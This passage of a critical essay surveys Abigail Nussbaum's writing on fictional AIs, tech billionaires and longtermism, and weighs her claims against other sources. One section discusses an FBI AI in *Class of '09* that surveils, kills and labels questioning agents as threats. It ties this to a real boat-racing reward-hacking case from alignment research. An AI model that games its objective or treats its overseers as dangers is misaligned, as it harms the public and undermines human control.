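In a comment on her *Ex Machina* post, a reader named Adam had questioned the basis of such stories, asking why being in a cage would bother a machine at all, since caring about things is what humans do. Nussbaum replied that a story has to give Ava something in common with us, or she couldn't take part in it, and that if Ava is sentient, there is no reason she wouldn't want her freedom. The film's recordings of screaming androids give good grounds for thinking she is sentient. Newitz and the makers of *Humans* remove the doubt by giving their robots minds.

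Some critics objected to that. A writer in Overland complained that shows like *Humans* assume machines that keep getting better at learning will eventually cross a barrier and understand people. The novelist Peter Watts was more sarcastic, and in *"Humans"? They Weren't Kidding* he called the series a pleasant introduction to AI for anyone who had never thought about it and was unlikely to do so again.

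Some of Nussbaum's arguments don't depend on the machine having a mind. Caleb takes Kyoko for a human being and still doesn't ask what is going on, which reflects badly on him whether or not she feels anything. The husband in *Humans* can lose his job to a synth that has no mind. Katherine Cross made a similar case in Flash Art about real products, which she says imitate people without being intelligent and reflect an ideal of the docile female service employee. Her criticism is of the people who design and buy these products, so it holds even if the products feel nothing.

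But Nussbaum's complaint that Garland hides Ava's perspective makes sense only if Ava has one. The wrong done to Paladin likewise depends on Paladin being a person, with a mind and interests of its own, whatever the law says. People can easily misjudge that mind. Paladin's makers gave it a brain to impress humans, and Eliasz looks for the real Paladin there. Paladin does have a mind, and Eliasz is wrong only about where it is.

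## Her essays on technology billionaires and on generative AI

In 2023 and 2024, Nussbaum wrote two long columns about both real and invented technology. Earlier columns in A Political History of the Future had mostly kept to one work, but these each followed a stock figure through many books, films and series. The first was about the technology billionaire, and the second was about artificial intelligences such as Ava and Paladin, which have minds because their authors gave them minds.

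### The inventor as prophet

Nussbaum published *The Tech Billionaire* at Lawyers, Guns & Money on 13 September 2023, after thinking about the subject for more than a year. She takes the term "iconographies" from Neal Stephenson's 2008 novel *Anathem*, where it means a society's stock images of its scientists, such as the lovable absent-minded one or the wise elder statesman. Stephenson's list leaves out the entrepreneur-inventor, whose inventions change everyday life and who uses them to become rich and pose as a prophet of technology.

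Her history of this figure covers both real people and fictional ones. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford built legends around themselves, with help from the press. By the middle of the twentieth century such men were rarer, because much of the exciting science came from NASA and from institutes like Bell Labs, which played down individuals. But comic-book inventors such as Tony Stark, who becomes Iron Man, kept the type alive. When Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and later Mark Zuckerberg made their fortunes, people were ready to see them the same way. The media sought their opinions on public policy, and politicians treated creating a social network as a qualification for saving public education. Fiction flattered them too. In *Star Trek: Discovery*, set in a future that has supposedly outgrown money, a character names Elon Musk as a scientist who changed the world.

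Nussbaum's best evidence that executives copied the image is Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company, Theranos, was a fraud. Holmes modelled her appearance on Jobs's and hired designers from Apple, but she never had a working product. She was imitating another executive, so her case shows more about the legend of Jobs than about novels or comics. Nussbaum admits some of the weak points in her history. Her claim that the decline of real inventor-industrialists was connected to government science rests only on instinct, and she says she isn't willing to do the research to prove it.

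The novelist Charles Stross gave more direct examples a few months later, in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...* Zuckerberg spent $10 billion trying to create the Metaverse from Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Musk lands rockets on barges named after ships in Iain M. Banks's novels about a socialist utopia. Both men clearly took ideas from science fiction. Stross thinks they also absorbed its politics, and he blames the racism and faith in unrestrained capitalism that he finds in older American science fiction. The barges weaken his argument a little, since Musk seems to have enjoyed Banks's novels without adopting their socialism.

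Nussbaum puts more of the blame on the people who believe the billionaires. She noticed fiction turning against billionaires in 2019, with an episode of *Black Mirror* about the well-meaning but helpless head of a social network. By then the reputations of real technology billionaires were falling. (She lists Facebook's part in a genocide in Cambodia among the reasons, but the country was Myanmar.) The 2021 series *Made for Love* was harsher. Its billionaire, Byron Gogol, dislikes smells, so his home has none, and he plans to merge his wife's personality with his own through a brain chip. Nussbaum is interested in how his wealth has led him to believe that everyone shares his odd preferences, and how nobody who works for him ever suggests otherwise.

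She appreciated *Glass Onion* (2022), which many people took as a takedown of Musk, but she wasn't sure it went far enough. Laughing at a rich fool lets viewers feel rebellious without asking which institutions keep him in place. *Don't Look Up* (2021) comes closer to what she wants. In it, a mogul who hopes to mine an approaching comet persuades the American government not to destroy it. He has impressive touchscreens but untested equipment, and nobody holds him to a professional standard before trusting him to protect the Earth. In Vauhini Vara's novel *The Immortal King Rao* (2022), a computer magnate replaces government with an algorithm. It is supposed to reward people for the value of their work, but they earn credit mainly by buying his company's products.

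The historian Jill Lepore has since addressed the same problem by focusing on the machines. According to Scientific American, her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* is about how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, which stories of a robot apocalypse leave out.

### Her attack on longtermism

Near the end of the essay, Nussbaum argues that billionaires believe the science fiction of their youth is bound to come true, including AI, self-driving cars, brain chips and people living in simulations. She adds that the promised technology has not arrived. That claim was too sweeping even in September 2023, when driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco.

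She finds the same faith in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. She says the billionaires "more or less commissioned" it from sympathetic academics, and that it really serves selfishness and the concentration of power. She bases her account of longtermists' beliefs on a passage by Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's fiercest critics. According to Torres, the philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2021 that we should judge actions by their effects a hundred or even a thousand years later. Torres says this would put the birth of 10⁴⁵ digital people ahead of helping the poor or the victims of climate change. Nussbaum concludes that longtermists would accept billions of deaths from climate change as long as a few enclaves survived to work on space travel and AI. She also calls the philosophy eugenicist, because she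 thinks it values people by their supposed intelligence.

MacAskill states his own view more modestly. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better. He concludes that the long-term future is *a* key priority, which leaves room for others. He also treats climate change as a harm to future generations and strongly supports clean energy, so he does not propose the bargain Nussbaum describes.

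Torres did not invent the stronger version. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. In a 2019 draft, they went further and said that we could often begin by ignoring the first hundred or even thousand years. Someone who accepts the strong version has to explain why a small chance of helping a vast future population shouldn't always come before relieving suffering now. That serious objection would have made a better argument than the one about selfishness. MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and its early focus was global poverty.

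Her suspicion about money has some basis. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded longtermist projects until his company collapsed in 2022, and Musk called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy. But philosophers were making these arguments well before Silicon Valley money was funding them, and Derek Parfit was writing about the moral importance of future people in 1984.

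The charge of eugenics doesn't fit MacAskill well, because he counts future people's interests equally and doesn't rank people by intelligence. The closest support for it is in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, an early longtermist text, where he suggested that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. His reason was economic, but the suggestion is close to what Nussbaum feared. She might have found it if she had read beyond Torres. Stross also relies on Torres for his account of longtermism, so his agreement with Nussbaum adds little evidence for her view.

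### Artificial people

Nussbaum published *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI* in the same series on 30 July 2024. She says at the start that she is "skeptical, to the point of disdain" about what companies were then selling as artificial intelligence, and suspects that science fiction bears much of the blame for the public's misunderstanding of it.

She begins with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which science takes over God's role as creator at a time when people were gaining new power over nature. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from Czech, for artificial workers whose wish for a better life nobody acknowledges. Čapek was writing about what industry did to human workers. Isaac Asimov popularised the word in English but dropped the politics. His robots seem conscious, yet most don't mind serving people or having limits built into their behaviour.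 The stories tend to deal with middle-class worries, as in "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), where a housewife is first repelled by the household robot and then attracted to it.

Asimov also wrote about Multivac, a giant computer that runs society. In "Franchise" (1955), it has modelled the voters so well that it can settle an election by questioning one man. Nussbaum thinks the fear here is that such a machine would make people childish. But Multivac is more an overworked servant than a tyrant, and in a 1958 story it plots to end its own existence. Similarly, the Minds, the vast computers that run Banks's utopia, are far more capable than the humans they look after. But they also fight the wars that let those humans feel virtuous, and one is so damaged by this that it kills itself. Nussbaum calls the fictional AI "at once a person, a god, and a slave".

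She then picks out three later ideas. One is that a machine may be a person yet unable to escape the purpose it was made for. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a company builds a robot child to love his owner unconditionally, and after she abandons him, he spends centuries trying to get back to her. In *M3GAN* (2022), a robot companion ordered to protect a girl takes violent revenge on anyone who upsets her.

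Another is that a machine might perceive the world differently. The computer in the series *Person of Interest* predicts disasters by running simulations and has trouble telling them from reality. A character in Ray Nayler's novel *The Mountain in the Sea* (2022) wonders what sort of person an android would be if it never forgot anything and could relive any moment as though it were happening now.

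The last idea is that a machine may not relate to people as they expect. The hero of *Her* learns that the operating system he loves is in love with hundreds of others too. Nussbaum, writing in 2024, also cites *Ex Machina*, where she says Ava reveals a completely alien view of herself and the world. In 2016 she had wanted the film to show more of how alien Ava was.

### Things that only look like people

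In all these stories, an AI is a person. Nussbaum thinks it has to be, because the old fear of creating life depends on the creature being able to judge its creators. But by 2024, she writes, "AI" had come to mean an engine that imitates a person "without even an ounce of awareness or understanding". It takes in people's writing and prejudices and returns them rearranged. She sees a danger that someone in Silicon Valley will build "a sophisticated autocomplete engine" and use his power to demand that everyone treat it as their superior.

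Nussbaum argues that science fiction writers paid little attention to the mistake of treating a thing as a person, since people more often treat a person as a thing. Her main exception is *Blindsight*, a 2006 novel by Peter Watts, in which a human crew meets aliens that are intelligent but may not be conscious. Watts draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and people outside the room think he understands the language. Nussbaum adds that humans look for intention everywhere, and may look hardest in a machine that serves them, because it is flattering to think that a servant has noticed them and chosen to help.

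She found writers becoming more suspicious of such servants. In Charlie Jane Anders's *All the Birds in the Sky* (2016), an AI on people's phones steers them towards new friends and good causes. Naomi Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms", a Hugo finalist in 2024, starts with a similar app, but the app turns out to be an ordinary algorithm that companies soon learn to exploit. In Nayler's novel, most people's closest friend is a program with no consciousness, because it seems interested in them and they don't have to give anything back.

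*Mrs. Davis*, a 2023 comedy series, is about an app that works as a substitute for God, answering people's prayers and setting them tasks. It sends a nun to find and destroy the Holy Grail. The plot is so full of miracles and coincidences that Nussbaum half expected the app to be real too. Instead, the nun discovers that it came out of a corporate marketing exercise, and tells it, "You weren't made to care. You were made to satisfy."

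Nussbaum thinks *Class of '09* (2023) is the weaker series, but it has the more interesting machine. An FBI agent who has seen, and sometimes suffered, the unfairness of American justice hears a proposal for an artificial detective that wouldn't be prejudiced against black suspects or defer to rich white ones. It would suspect everyone at first, then eliminate people until only the culprit was left. Nussbaum admits that the argument half persuades the viewer, although real systems of this kind often inherit prejudice from their data. The FBI adopts the system and tells it to reduce crime. The system does so by watching everyone, taking away civil rights and occasionally killing people, and it eventually classes agents who question it as a danger to the public.

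The FBI's system carried out its instructions more thoroughly than anyone wanted, though nobody had corrupted it and it hadn't turned evil. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make systems do what their designers intend, study the same problem. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program that they had rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. M3GAN fails in much the same way, though Nussbaum discusses her as a person and the FBI's system as a thing. A machine can fail like this whether or not it has a mind.

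Both series end with someone switching the AI off and life going back to normal, which Nussbaum finds conservative. She prefers Ai Jiang's novelette *I AM AI*, another Hugo finalist that year. Its narrator, a woman with cybernetic implants, writes articles for clients who believe they are paying for an AI. They praise the supposed AI's rare sensitivity and, the story implies, would never hire a human. Nussbaum had seen a similar reversal in *Autonomous*, where employers want people to behave more like robots.

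She closes by predicting that writers will always be drawn more to AIs that are people. But she sees a new kind of story that treats AI as an unthinking extension of its makers. She writes that any servant we build will probably be "us in a different form", and that we will be responsible for what it does.

### Awareness, originality and responsibility

Nussbaum makes at least three claims about real AI here, and they don't stand or fall together.

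She asserts that the systems of 2024 had no awareness but gives no argument for this. People's habit of seeing minds everywhere explains how they could be wrong about a chatbot, but it doesn't prove that they are. The philosopher David Chalmers was more cautious a year earlier in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023). He thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, because they lacked features that several leading theories require. But he saw a serious chance, at least one in five, that their successors would be conscious within ten years. He also answered the point about autocomplete by arguing that training a system only to predict the next word doesn't determine what goes on inside it when it predicts well, just as evolution produced eyes and wings by selecting only for survival and reproduction.

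Her claim that AI only rearranges what people have already made has held up less well. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes left-wing publications for treating this kind of claim as settled, and quotes The Nation, The New Republic and The New York Review of Books. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026).

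The model can't have copied its answer, because nobody had solved the problem before. Nussbaum could still call the proof a remix of published methods, but that isn't much of a criticism when human mathematicians recombine published methods all the time and the result solves an eighty-year-old problem. She was writing two years before this result, mostly about machines that produce text and pictures, where her complaint is stronger. The proof also doesn't show that the model was aware of anything. *Blindsight* had already given her a way to separate problem-solving from awareness, since its aliens can solve hard problems whether or not they are conscious.

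Her claim about responsibility doesn't depend on the other two. A company that builds an aware machine would still be responsible for how it built the machine, as Paladin's makers should be. But the word "us" is too broad, because the designer who sold the FBI its system, the agent who adopted it and the public who lived under it are not equally to blame. She had been more exact a year earlier, when she named the executives, journalists and politicians she held responsible.

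### In 2025

The following spring, AI became controversial at Worldcon itself. In *Statement From Worldcon Chair* (2025), dated 30 April, the chair of Seattle Worldcon 2025 disclosed that volunteers had used ChatGPT to help vet people who wanted to speak on panels. More than 1,300 had applied. The volunteers entered only names into a script that automated the usual online searches, and the chair said team members had checked the results. In the *May 6th Statement From Chair and Program Division Head*, the chair apologised for the first statement and acknowledged that using ChatGPT had itself caused harm.

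In her post about the convention that August, Nussbaum called the event very impressive overall but complained of technical problems throughout the weekend and an infuriating awards ceremony. She did not mention ChatGPT in the post.

A month earlier, in *Recent Reading Roundup 63* (2025), Nussbaum had recommended Nnedi Okorafor's *Death of the Author*, about Zelu, a disabled Nigerian-American writer whose novel becomes a worldwide bestseller. Okorafor includes chapters of that novel, *Rusted Robots*, in which tribes of robots and AIs fight over Nigeria after humans have gone. Zelu's own world has AI assistants and self-driving cars, but Nussbaum thought the book was mainly about Zelu's family and her difficult character. She read the robots as people too. Their hero has to replace parts of its body after an accident, much as Zelu, paralysed since childhood, learns to walk with a mechanical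 exoskeleton. Nussbaum found the parallel obvious, but felt that the two halves of the novel never quite formed a whole.
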